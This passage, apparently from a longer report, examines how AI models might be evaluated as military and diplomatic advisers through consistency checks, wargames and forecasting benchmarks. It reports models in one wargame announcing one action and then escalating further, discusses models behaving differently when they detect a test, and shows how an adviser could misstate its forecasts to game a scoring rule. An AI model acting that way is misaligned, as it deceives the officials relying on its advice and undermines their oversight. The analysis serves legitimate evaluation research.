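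Recommendations also differ from forecasts in that two options can be equally good. An adviser that recommends the depots on Monday and the command posts on Tuesday may have made a mistake, or it may have no reason to prefer either. If it has no reason to prefer either, it should tell the commander. Choosing at random can also be sensible, as in rock, paper, scissors, because the opponent can't predict the choice. Contradictory recommendations therefore show error or indifference, unless the adviser has such a reason to vary its choice.

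If one is willing to assume that every escalation prompt has exactly one best option, the repeated runs even give a minimum error rate. All five runs agree on 43% of prompts and at least four agree on 67%, so exactly four agree on 24%. On the other 33%, no more than three agree. Even if the most common answer were right every time, the share of correct answers could be no higher than

0.43 × 1 + 0.24 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.6 = 0.82

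At least 18% of the answers would then be wrong. The runs give no useful maximum error rate, because the most common answer might be wrong on nearly every prompt. A model that recommended a nuclear strike in every crisis would have a minimum error rate of zero, because its answers would never vary.

In the benchmark's escalation results, Gemini was by far the most consistent model, giving identical answers on 72% of prompts. It chose nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9% of answers, but it also chose no escalation more often than any other model. Consistency shows only that an official who asks again will probably get the same advice, not whether that advice is cautious or aggressive.

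An adviser can contradict itself occasionally and still be useful. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than people do. They generated 200,000 positions without pawns, where rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a blunder, and its estimate of the player's winning chances fell from 68% to 0 after the move was played.

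The chess program Leela plays at a superhuman level even though it sometimes contradicts itself, so an adviser that occasionally contradicts itself could still be better than the people it advises. Thousands of finished games show how good Leela is overall, and the consistency checks add a list of positions where it goes wrong. An adviser on ceasefires has no such record, so testers would have a list of its contradictions without knowing how much weight to give them.

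The number of contradictions testers find also depends on how hard they search. When Fluri and colleagues used an algorithm to search for Leela's failures, they found up to nine times as many as with random positions. An opponent who can influence what an AI adviser reads, for instance by planting false reports, might search for its failures in the same way.

### When the model writes its own answer

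Staff officers more often ask advisers for memos than for multiple-choice answers. A fixed list of options may force a model to pick a response it would never have suggested. To check for this, Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of the prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option. If a model often picks that option, its original percentages partly reflect choices among responses it would not otherwise have recommended. If it seldom does, the list was probably adequate, although a model might also tend to avoid "None of the above" whatever the list contains.

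In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) had models answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. They gave five models, all now outdated, a description of a crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and asked each to recommend a course of action to the American president. They ran 20 simulations per model, collected 20 answers in each, and compared all 190 pairs of answers within each simulation.

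BERTScore measures how similar two texts are. It represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, matches each word to the most similar word in the other text, and combines the similarities into one score. The inconsistency score is 1 minus this score, averaged over all pairs of texts. Identical texts score 0, and texts with nothing in common score about 1.

The researchers altered a set of answers to general questions and measured the change to learn what the values in between mean. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the form gave 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or more as a sign that two texts differ in meaning. All five models were inconsistent enough to indicate such differences, even when the researchers removed country names.

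Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses each word, should make its answers to a repeated question more consistent, but rewording the question can still change them. At a temperature of zero, a model always takes the most probable next word, so the same prompt should produce much the same text each time. Shrivastava and colleagues set the temperature to zero and changed the wording of the prompt without changing its meaning. For most of the models, this could produce more inconsistency than random sampling had. Two officers who describe the same crisis in their own words might therefore receive different advice, even from a system that answers consistently when the same prompt is repeated.

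The score measures how much two texts differ, but not whether the difference matters. Two memos that disagree about which ally to phone first could score as high as two that disagree about whether to open fire. Multiple choice makes disagreements about opening fire easy to count, but it limits the model to recommendations that the test's designers chose in advance. Using both formats on the same scenarios would show whether a tendency found in one also appears in the other.

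### Good practice and its limits

For tests without an answer key, Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each prompt, shuffling the options, varying the states involved, testing related domains separately and checking whether the options leave out answers that models would give. These steps help distinguish a model's real tendency from a chance result of one run or one set of options. They don't show whether the tendency is desirable, and several features of the benchmark make that difficult to judge.

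The researchers chose fixed options because they allow controlled comparisons, and say that the format is not meant to reproduce how people use or should use these models. A single question leaves out the opponent's reply, which simulated crises include.

The benchmark also has no human baseline. Unless generals or diplomats answer the same prompts, nobody can tell whether GLM's 23% is higher than a human staff's rate. Jensen and colleagues had already suggested in their 2025 study that their scenarios be given to scholars and foreign-policy professionals. This would show where models and people differ, though experts also disagree with one another.

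All the prompts are in English, but several of the states in them would ask their questions in another language. This could matter a good deal. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese.

The researchers kept the full 2025 dataset private so that new models would not learn from it, but they have released the nuclear scenarios, prompts and answers. Other researchers can now check the work, and developers may also train future models on the released material, deliberately or not. If a later model chooses nuclear options less often, that could be because it was trained on the test.

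The difference between the models' answers for North Korea and the United States is the hardest result to interpret. It may come from how the models' training text describes North Korea. It may also be strategically appropriate, as Jensen and colleagues acknowledge, since a state with weaker conventional forces might have more reason to rely on nuclear threats. Training a model to give both states the same answers would remove the difference from the benchmark, but it might make the advice to one of them worse.

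## What do simulated crises and wargames show?

A wargame is a structured simulation in which players make decisions and an umpire or a set of rules determines the results. Unlike a benchmark question, which ends once the model answers, a wargame includes the other side's response. In a real crisis, that response can turn a sensible first move into a mistake. Governments have long used wargames to study conflicts with few precedents, and researchers now run them with AI models as the players.

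### Experts and models in the same crisis

The nuclear benchmark had no human baseline. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports one for a different test, a wargame given to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all three.

The teams advise the American president while many small Chinese militia boats confront a US carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis. On the first move, each team recommends a response and decides how far the crew may use a new AI-enabled weapon. On the second move, whatever the team advised, it learns that the president used the weapon and that a misfire caused casualties among the militia, and it plans what to do next. The designers wrote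 the game so that no action is best.

In the AI games, a single model wrote out a discussion among six invented players and then stated what their team chose. Each model played 80 games in each configuration. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy, its crew's training and whether China wanted to escalate.

Overall, the models behaved much like the experts. China's posture affected the choices of both groups, but the weapon's accuracy did not. The researchers compared how often experts and models chose each of the 21 possible actions. They found no significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the most capable model matched the experts least often. These matches are approximate because, with 48 teams, the margin of error for an action that half of them chose is about 14 percentage points. A model could differ from the experts by that much without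 the test detecting it.

The models were sometimes more restrained than the experts. On the first move, all three were more likely to order the crews to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let the AI weapon do the targeting. After a restrained first move, 65% of the expert teams turned to aggressive actions on the second, compared with 86% of GPT-4o's teams.

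Human and simulated players differed more in their discussions than in their decisions. The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony." Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team chose. A staff that asked one of these models to argue the case from several points of view might therefore have received the same view each time.

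Longer discussions made all three models more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but left GPT-4o more aggressive than they were. With longer discussions, the models also chose more actions in total, which took all three further from the experts. The researchers chose the discussion length for the final comparison after seeing these results. How closely a model resembles the experts therefore depends partly on the discussion length, which has nothing to do with the crisis.

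### How to score escalation

In that game, a team's first move had no effect on the situation it faced in its second. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which consequences accumulated. Eight invented nations, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 turns. On each turn they chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the results. The five models tested date from 2023 or earlier.

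To compare games, the researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity, *x*, and gave each action a score:

score = 2ˣ − 4

De-escalation (*x* = 1) scores −2, a neutral action 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. The escalation score is the total for a nation's actions in one turn, averaged over the eight nations. The table gives results for the neutral scenario, in which no attack has taken place before the game starts.

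| Model | Violent non-nuclear actions per game | Nuclear actions per game | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat | 6.0 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4-Base | 16.3 | 20.4 | 19.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.4 | 1.2 | 20.9 |

Every model escalated at the start, and no model's escalation score fell significantly over the 14 turns. In some games, the score also jumped by more than 50% in a single turn, and the researchers could not predict these jumps.

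The ranking is harder to interpret because the score adds up everything a nation does. Fifteen acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear attack, and some models took many more actions than others. GPT-4 never used violence but scored twice as high as Llama, which used it about six times a game. GPT-4-Base took 17 times as many nuclear actions as GPT-3.5 and scored slightly lower. Rivera and colleagues also tried other weightings, but any single total requires choosing how many military exercises equal a nuclear war. An official who mainly fears a catastrophe would learn more from the counts of violent and nuclear actions.

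Unlike the other four models, GPT-4-Base had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Its much higher nuclear count suggests that this training restrains models, at least in games like this one.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The most detailed of these experiments, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), uses newer models, though they too now have successors. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War. One power has better technology and more warheads, while the other has a much larger army and a leader inclined to take risks. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

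A turn has three phases. In the reflection phase, the model assesses the situation, the opponent's credibility and its own ability to judge both. In the forecast phase, it predicts the opponent's next action and states its confidence. In the decision phase, it announces what it intends to do (the signal) and then chooses what to do (the action), which may be different. The text from each phase goes into the prompt for the next. Both sides move at the same time and see each other's signal and action only after the turn ends, so each has to anticipate what the other will do.

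Each side chooses from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models receive only verbal descriptions of the options, while the program assigns each one a value from −95 to 1,000. The side that chooses the higher option generally gains territory in proportion to the gap. A lead of five points wins outright; otherwise, the side ahead on the last turn wins.

The program also simulates accidents. Any action at the nuclear level, which begins with an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration, has a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one that is one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident learns that the change was accidental.

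| Model | Wins and losses, no deadline | Wins and losses, deadline | Games in which it reached 450 or more | Signals that matched actions | Average forecast error (ladder points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | 72% | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | 75% | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | 50% | 149 |

When Claude acted at the lower end of the escalation ladder, it did what it had announced 84% of the time. In the middle range, where nuclear threats begin, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

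The forecasts are the easiest part to evaluate because each can be checked one turn later. GPT, for example, predicted that its opponents would be more restrained than they were, by 43 points on average. An evaluator could ask an adviser for the same kind of forecast in any wargame. These errors, however, show only how well the models predicted other AI models.

### What the 95% figure refers to

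Press coverage of the study centred on the figure of 95%, or 20 of 21 games, which the paper uses for two different results. In 20 games, both sides reached the level of nuclear signalling (125 or more on the ladder), and in all 21 at least one side did. In 20 games, the crisis also reached 450, the value of a limited nuclear strike on a military target, and Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use. The one game that did not reach 450 was GPT's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns.

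Accounts of the study have blurred these definitions. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) applies the first 95% to games in which at least one side signalled. The second 95% is also ambiguous, because the band from 450 upwards includes two options, at 850 and 950, in which a state threatens or prepares a strike on cities but does not launch it. A game could therefore count as tactical use without anyone firing a nuclear weapon. It could also count because of an accident, since a state that moves tactical weapons forward (175) and then has an accident of three steps has carried out a nuclear strike.

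All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents that followed GPT's choice of a lower option. A similar mix-up affects the finding that nuclear threats seldom work. Payne's article for King's College London, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), reports that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after tactical nuclear use. In the paper, 25% is the figure for all nuclear-level actions, including mere announcements, and the figure at the tactical threshold is 18%.

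### How a deadline reversed the results

Nine games had no deadline, only a 40-turn limit, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Against other models, Claude won all its games without a deadline and 33% of those with one. GPT's win rate rose from 0% without a deadline to 75% with one. The highest action GPT took in a typical game also rose, from 175 on the escalation scale (moving nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between a threat against cities and a final warning).

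These percentages come from only a few games. By the method used earlier for clean records, GPT's four straight losses are compatible with a true win rate of up to 53%, and Claude's six straight wins with a true win rate as low as 61%. The two models played each other six times and won three games each. Even if the deadline made no difference, all three of GPT's wins would fall under the same condition 10% of the time. The change in GPT's behaviour is harder to attribute to chance. GPT reached 450 in only one of its six appearances without a deadline (its game against itself counts twice) but in all eight with one. If deadlines had no effect, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

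It is less clear that the deadline caused the change, because Payne did not run the same crisis with and without one. The games with no deadline concerned alliances and rising powers, while those with a deadline included a scenario in which the enemy is about to launch a nuclear attack. The briefing for that scenario says that "success requires decisive nuclear action." The briefing for another says that defeat means the destruction of the state and that all options must be considered. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadline caused the change.

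The rules also reward a late strike. The game ends at the deadline and the side with more territory wins, so neither side faces the consequences of the last turn. In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT wrote on the final turn that it was behind and that there was "no future turn to recover." It chose a limited nuclear strike and won. The choice made sense under the rules, though it may be alarming as statecraft. A real commander who used a nuclear weapon to win a mining concession would still have to deal with the consequences.

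Payne concludes that a model that seems safe in one time frame may be dangerous in another, and that evaluators should test models in several time frames. This advice holds even if the size of the effect is uncertain. A ministry could give an AI adviser the same ceasefire proposal twice, once with a mediator who will stay as long as necessary and once with one who leaves on Friday, and see whether the recommendation changes.

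### From simulated leaders to real advisers

Several other features of the game make it a poor guide to how often an adviser would recommend nuclear weapons. Every game had a winner, so a compromise that left both sides better off could not count as a success. Accidents could make an action more escalatory but never less, and 18 of the 21 games had at least one accident. No model chose any of the eight options that involved concessions, which Payne calls "somewhat alarming." But under the rules, the side that acts less forcefully loses territory, and according to several briefings, backing down will bring further challenges or the loss of allies. A model could refuse to make concessions because it believed the briefing.

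The models also played leaders with assigned personalities. One of the two roles was an "unpredictable" and "cunning" premier whose prestige depended on defying a rival power. An adviser instead sets out options for someone else. A model that threatens cities when told to be that premier might, as an adviser, give a worried official a list of ways to calm things down. It might also be less careful about suggesting extreme options, because someone else makes the final decision. The game does not test either possibility.

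The nuclear benchmark shows how much the format of a test can matter. The same GPT-5.2 almost never recommended using nuclear weapons there, but it was answering single questions, while Payne put it through long contests that it could lose. Neither result gives a general rate of nuclear use for the model, because the rate depends on the situation.

Panda and Reddie object more generally to letting models play each other and calling the result a wargame, which they consider a "category error." They argue that wargames are a way to study human judgement under pressure, and that their value lies in how and why people reach their decisions, which is why players discuss their reasoning after the game. Games between models, in their view, produce data about language models, not about the people who would fight a nuclear war.

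Payne agrees with part of this. He presents his results as "machine psychology," a study of how models reason, and says that nobody proposes to let them make nuclear decisions. But he also wants to use such games to explore how real crises unfold, if researchers first calibrate the models against known patterns of human reasoning. The disagreement is about whether that calibration is possible, and with what evidence.

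A wargame between language models can show what a model tends to recommend, which is the data needed to evaluate it as an adviser. But it can't show whether the advice would work, because that depends on how people on the other side would respond. If a model recommends a nuclear threat because its simulated opponents tend to back down, for example, the recommendation is sound only to the extent that those opponents behave like a real government.

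Panda and Reddie also suggest, as Rivera and colleagues did before them, that the models escalated because they learned from the published literature on strategy, which covers threats and resolve far more than backing down. States also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on public documents would learn the exaggeration and miss the doubts. Panda and Reddie call their explanation plausible but uncertain, and Rivera and colleagues say theirs still needs testing.

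Panda and Reddie are less reliable on the role of training from human feedback. They attribute to Payne the idea that this training makes models more likely to escalate. His hypothesis is closer to the reverse, that the training made GPT restrained by default but enough pressure could overcome the restraint. His account fits better with the high number of nuclear actions by GPT-4-Base, which had no such training.

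### Testing the system that people will use

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the model's instructions. A military or foreign ministry would add its own instructions, documents and settings. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment to see how much such changes matter. They used the neutral scenario and one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran ten simulations for each change.

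| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature lowered to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation added | not stated | 8% |
| Model told to weigh its aims against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Model told to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

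The added instructions made up fewer than 50 of the prompt's roughly 1,800 words. Using the lowest temperature reduced violent actions by more than 80%, as did the instruction to think about de-escalation. The instruction also eliminated nuclear actions.

Elbaum and Panter's results do not establish their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They expected the small model to be a hard test because its developers had done less to make it safe. But without any changes it scored 6.37, lower than GPT-4 (9.8) and GPT-3.5 (20.9) in the original experiment, on what appears to be the same scale. Ten simulations without a nuclear action are also compatible with a true rate of nuclear action of about one simulation in four, by the same calculation as for any clean record.

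A model that escalates less after being told to think about de-escalation has followed an instruction, but it has not necessarily shown better judgement. The experiment did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a state that never responded to an invasion would still score well on escalation. Elbaum and Panter themselves write that not all escalation is undesirable, and that the goal should be advice that fits the user's needs.

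Instructions do not always work as intended. When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's three priorities to the briefing, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels more often. It may have given more weight to the first priority, protecting American lives. The same models also ignored the instruction that their players were pacifists. A similar instruction cut Mistral's score by more than half, which nobody could have predicted from these experiments alone.

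Both sets of results are reasons to test the configured system, with the instructions, documents and settings that officials will use. Testing the bare model can show which tendencies the configuration has to correct, but not whether it corrects them. A system that passes may no longer pass if somebody rewrites its instructions.

### What it would mean to validate a wargame

Panda and Reddie call for a more disciplined approach to validating wargames that involve AI. The validation needed depends on the claim the game is meant to support. For example, to test the claim that a model escalates more under a deadline, an evaluator could run each crisis with and without a deadline, swapping the sides and rewording the briefing. The evaluator could then change the rules so that accidents sometimes make an action milder, or so that a negotiated settlement counts as a good result for both sides.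 The effect would be a tendency of the model if it persisted through these changes, and a response to the scoring if it vanished once a settlement could win.

A claim that the advice would succeed against a real opponent needs evidence about people. Games with human players can provide some, as in the study by Lamparth and colleagues, but experts around a table are not leaders in a crisis and know that nobody will die. A model that matches their decisions has therefore matched only a proxy for what real leaders would do. For nuclear war no better comparison exists, because no two states have ever fought one.

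Payne's evidence of realism is that the models' behaviour resembles patterns in the literature. For example, he compares GPT's underestimates of its opponents to the wishful thinking of human leaders. Such comparisons are suggestive, but there are so many theories of international conflict that 329 turns of play will contain behaviour that resembles most of them. A stricter test would be to specify in advance which human pattern the models should reproduce in which scenario, and then check whether they do.

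The models' written reasoning is no substitute for the discussion that follows a game with human players. In the games without a deadline, GPT often described accurately how its restraint was losing it territory, but it stayed restrained. Payne arranged the phases so that the reasoning always came before the decision, but this does not guarantee that the reasoning produced the decision.

Finally, to support a claim about a model's advice, evaluators need a game in which the model gives advice. Elbaum and Panter suggest putting human decision-makers into the simulation at critical moments, since models will not make all the decisions in real use. The evaluator could then see what the system recommends to a person who asks follow-up questions, hesitates or disagrees. Testing whether the advice improves that person's decisions would require separate experiments on the people who receive it.

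### Can a model tell that it is a test?

A wargame is also weaker evidence if the model detects that it is a simulation and behaves differently as a result. The model might be more careful because evaluators are likely to read its answers, or more reckless because nothing is at stake.

Researchers differ on whether to tell models that a crisis is simulated. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation. Lamparth and colleagues openly asked for a simulated wargame. When they also stressed to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were only role-playing as military decision-makers, the results did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about two old models, but both versions were openly simulated, so the test doesn't show how the models would act if they believed the crisis was real.

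Leaving out the word "simulation" does little to hide that a scenario is simulated. Rivera and colleagues named the nations after colours, numbered the days and provided a fixed list of actions. Payne called the leaders President Alpha and Premier Beta. In one of Payne's games, GPT justified its choice on the grounds that it was losing on "the only victory metric," a phrase that suits a game. The remark shows that the model took the rules into account, but not whether it believed it was being tested or whether such a belief affected its choice.

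An evaluator could test whether a model advises differently when it recognises a test by presenting one crisis in two forms. One would be a labelled wargame with turns and a score. The other would present the same facts as an ordinary staff request, with real place names and routine paperwork, sent through the system that officials use every day. If the recommendations differed, the results of the labelled game would be weak evidence of how the model advises in real use. Matching recommendations would not rule out the effect, because the model might have recognised both as tests.

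## Can an adviser be scored against what later happened?

An evaluator can also ask an AI model to forecast real events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, and wait. No war, election or peace conference happens twice, so each forecast can be tested only once. But the model can make hundreds of forecasts about events that have little in common, such as a ceasefire in Sudan, a rise in the oil price and a change of government in Prague. The evaluator can then check the model's calibration across all of them, as with the tank labels. If the model is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 events to which it gives a 70% chance should happen.

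Calibration is not enough to make forecasts useful. An adviser who knows that a third of ceasefires fail in their first year (an invented figure) could give every new ceasefire a 33% chance of failing. These forecasts would be calibrated but would not help a delegation that wants to know whether its own ceasefire will fail. A good score should also reward a forecaster for giving higher chances of failure to the ceasefires that later fail than to those that hold.

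### The Brier score

The Brier score does both. It is the squared difference between the stated probability *q* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*q* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The evaluator averages the scores over all questions. If the true chance of an event is *p*, the expected score is

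*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) calls a scoring rule "proper" if it makes honest reports optimal. The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no forecaster can reduce it. A score of 0.05 on questions about long-settled borders may therefore reflect less skill than 0.20 on close elections, so forecasters can be compared fairly only if they answer the same questions.

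Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.8, and one forecaster says 0.8 while another says 0.6. Their expected scores are 0.16 and 0.20, a gap of 0.04. Luck easily hides this gap on a single question, where the better forecaster is ahead by 0.12 if the event happens and behind by 0.28 if it does not. The difference has a standard deviation of 0.16 per question, so the average gap over *n* independent questions has a standard error of 0.16/√*n*. With 64 questions, the standard error is 0.02 and the expected gap is two standard errors, roughly the usual threshold for treating a difference as real.

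Even then, the observed gap would fall short of the threshold about half the time. Reaching the 80% power used earlier takes about 125 questions. If the second forecaster says 0.7 instead of 0.6, the 64-question figure rises to 256. With only ten questions, the forecaster who says 0.6 scores better 12% of the time and ties another 20%.

These numbers are manageable. Comparing two advisers by the success of their plans required 712 decisions in the earlier example, and a government had to act on each one. Two forecasters can answer the same questions without anyone acting on their answers, and an AI system can answer hundreds in a day.

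### The human record

People have scored experts' forecasts against later events for decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on forecasts he had collected from 284 experts since the 1980s. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

Some people did much better in later tournaments. According to *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026), the US government launched a tournament in 2010 in which teams competed to find the best ways of eliciting and combining probabilities of geopolitical events. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran it. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won with volunteers and called the best of them superforecasters.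 Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

Accurate forecasts do not by themselves make good policy. In a class on superforecasting that Edge (2015) published, the lecturer said the first tournaments had shown how to measure and improve accuracy, but were still at least two-thirds short of a mechanism that could guide policy precisely.

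### Where AI forecasters stand

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that contains only questions about events still undecided when the forecasters answer. Language models at the time did worse than superforecasters. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it says the statistical extrapolation it uses to cover the two years since then becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are being compared with a "frozen human baseline." Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' work, but the institute accepts the limitation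 and has planned a new human round.

The institute regards questions taken from prediction markets as the better test of judgement, because they often concern novel, one-off events. An AI system ranked above the superforecasters' median on these questions for the first time. However, the entrants receive the market price, which already combines many people's judgement. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 527 ForecastBench entrants, found that no entrant clearly beat the price after allowing for the number of comparisons, and neither did the superforecasters' median. A program that only repeated the price would therefore be hard to beat. A delegation preparing a secret ceasefire offer has no market price to consult, so these scores may overstate how well an adviser would do there.

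Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has compared a team of AI forecasting programs (bots) with its professional forecasters since 2024. To score a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave to what happened by the probability the professionals gave, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table converts each score into the probability the bots would have given to what happened if the professionals had given it 70%.

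| Season | Bots' average score | Equivalent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

In the spring, ten professionals and ten bots answered the same 99 questions, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions, so a bot could not make the team through luck on these 99. The 95% confidence interval for the score runs from −4.87 to 2.37, which includes zero. In terms of the last column, the bots' equivalent forecast could be anywhere from 67% to 72%. Wilson (2026) also reports no significant difference for the summer in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, although four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

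On 5 September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times notes that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that the cup covers four months, while many institutions need forecasts over years. The effects of a peace agreement would also take years to judge.

### How much of this concerns war and diplomacy?

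The headline results combine very different subjects. The spring questions on Metaculus covered geopolitics and nuclear risks, but also Tesla's quarterly deliveries. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that ForecastBench has included questions about the ratings of chess players. An AI could score well on average and still forecast ceasefires poorly, which is the reference class problem again.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested models on the 2026 war with Iran, which began after the models' training data ended. They chose 11 moments in the first days of the war and gave the models news published up to each one. They asked for probabilities on 42 questions in all, whose answers they could later check. The models were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on political ones involving several actors.

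The day before the first strikes, all the models treated the American military build-up as a sign that war was close. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash also gave weight to reports of progress at talks in Geneva, and gave higher odds than Claude Sonnet 4.6 that Washington would prefer sanctions or diplomacy. Claude's forecast was closer to what happened, but a model that always expected war would also have been closer than the other two.

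The 42 questions are also far from independent. If a model misjudges how far Iran will go, it will probably also be wrong about shipping, airspace and the Gulf states. If the scores had a correlation of 0.2 (an assumed figure), the design effect would be 9.2, and the 42 questions would provide about as much information as five independent ones. An evaluator would need questions from many crises to build a record on war and diplomacy.

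### Why a good forecaster may still be a bad adviser

A recommendation on whether to trade ground for monitoring rights depends on two conditional forecasts, one for making the trade and one for refusing it, and only one of them can be checked against what happened. Suppose the adviser gives the ceasefire a 70% chance of surviving with the trade and 55% without it. The delegation makes the trade, the ceasefire survives, and the first forecast earns a Brier score of 0.09. Another adviser who said 70% with the trade and 85% without it, and recommended against it, would get the same score. The score covers only the forecast for making the trade, while the recommendation depends on the difference between the two forecasts.

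A conditional forecast can also mislead even when it is accurate, for the same reason as a simple comparison of past campaigns. Opponents who already intend to keep the peace may be the most willing to accept monitors, so ceasefires with monitors could last longer even if monitoring achieved nothing. The delegation is asking a causal question, which is what the monitors would change. Statisticians write the chance that a ceasefire survives (*Y*) when it has monitors (*X*) as P(*Y* | *X*), and the chance that it survives if somebody sets *X* from outside as P(*Y* | do(*X*)).

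Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes one way to get closer to the causal answer. The forecaster adds suspected causes, such as how exhausted each army is, to the condition and checks whether monitors still make a difference. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but not for an AI system. The method corrects only for the factors someone thought to include, and no study has measured how well it works. The post also reports that when the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They have probably improved since, though the experts still thought them worse than top superforecasters.

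### Why honest scoring requires a lottery

Scoring only the chosen option also gives an adviser an incentive to misreport its beliefs. Suppose an adviser believes that striking the fuel depots has a 60% chance of ending a war within 90 days, and that striking the command posts has a 10% chance. If it reports both beliefs honestly, the government strikes the depots, and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). If it falsely gives the depots a 5% chance, the government strikes the command posts instead, and the adviser's expected score is 0.09, because only its honest 10% forecast is tested. The adviser has improved its score by steering the government towards the option it believes is much less likely to work.

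Economists and computer scientists studied this problem in decision markets, in which forecasters predict the result of each option and the decision-maker uses the predictions to choose. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that a rule of always taking the option with the best forecast does not always give forecasters a reason to be truthful, whichever scoring rule one uses. Chen and colleagues found that a random choice can restore honesty. Every option must have some chance of selection, and the forecaster's score for the selected option is divided by that chance. If option *i* has probability *D*ᵢ and expected score *L*ᵢ, the total expected score is

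Σ *D*ᵢ × (*L*ᵢ / *D*ᵢ) = Σ *L*ᵢ
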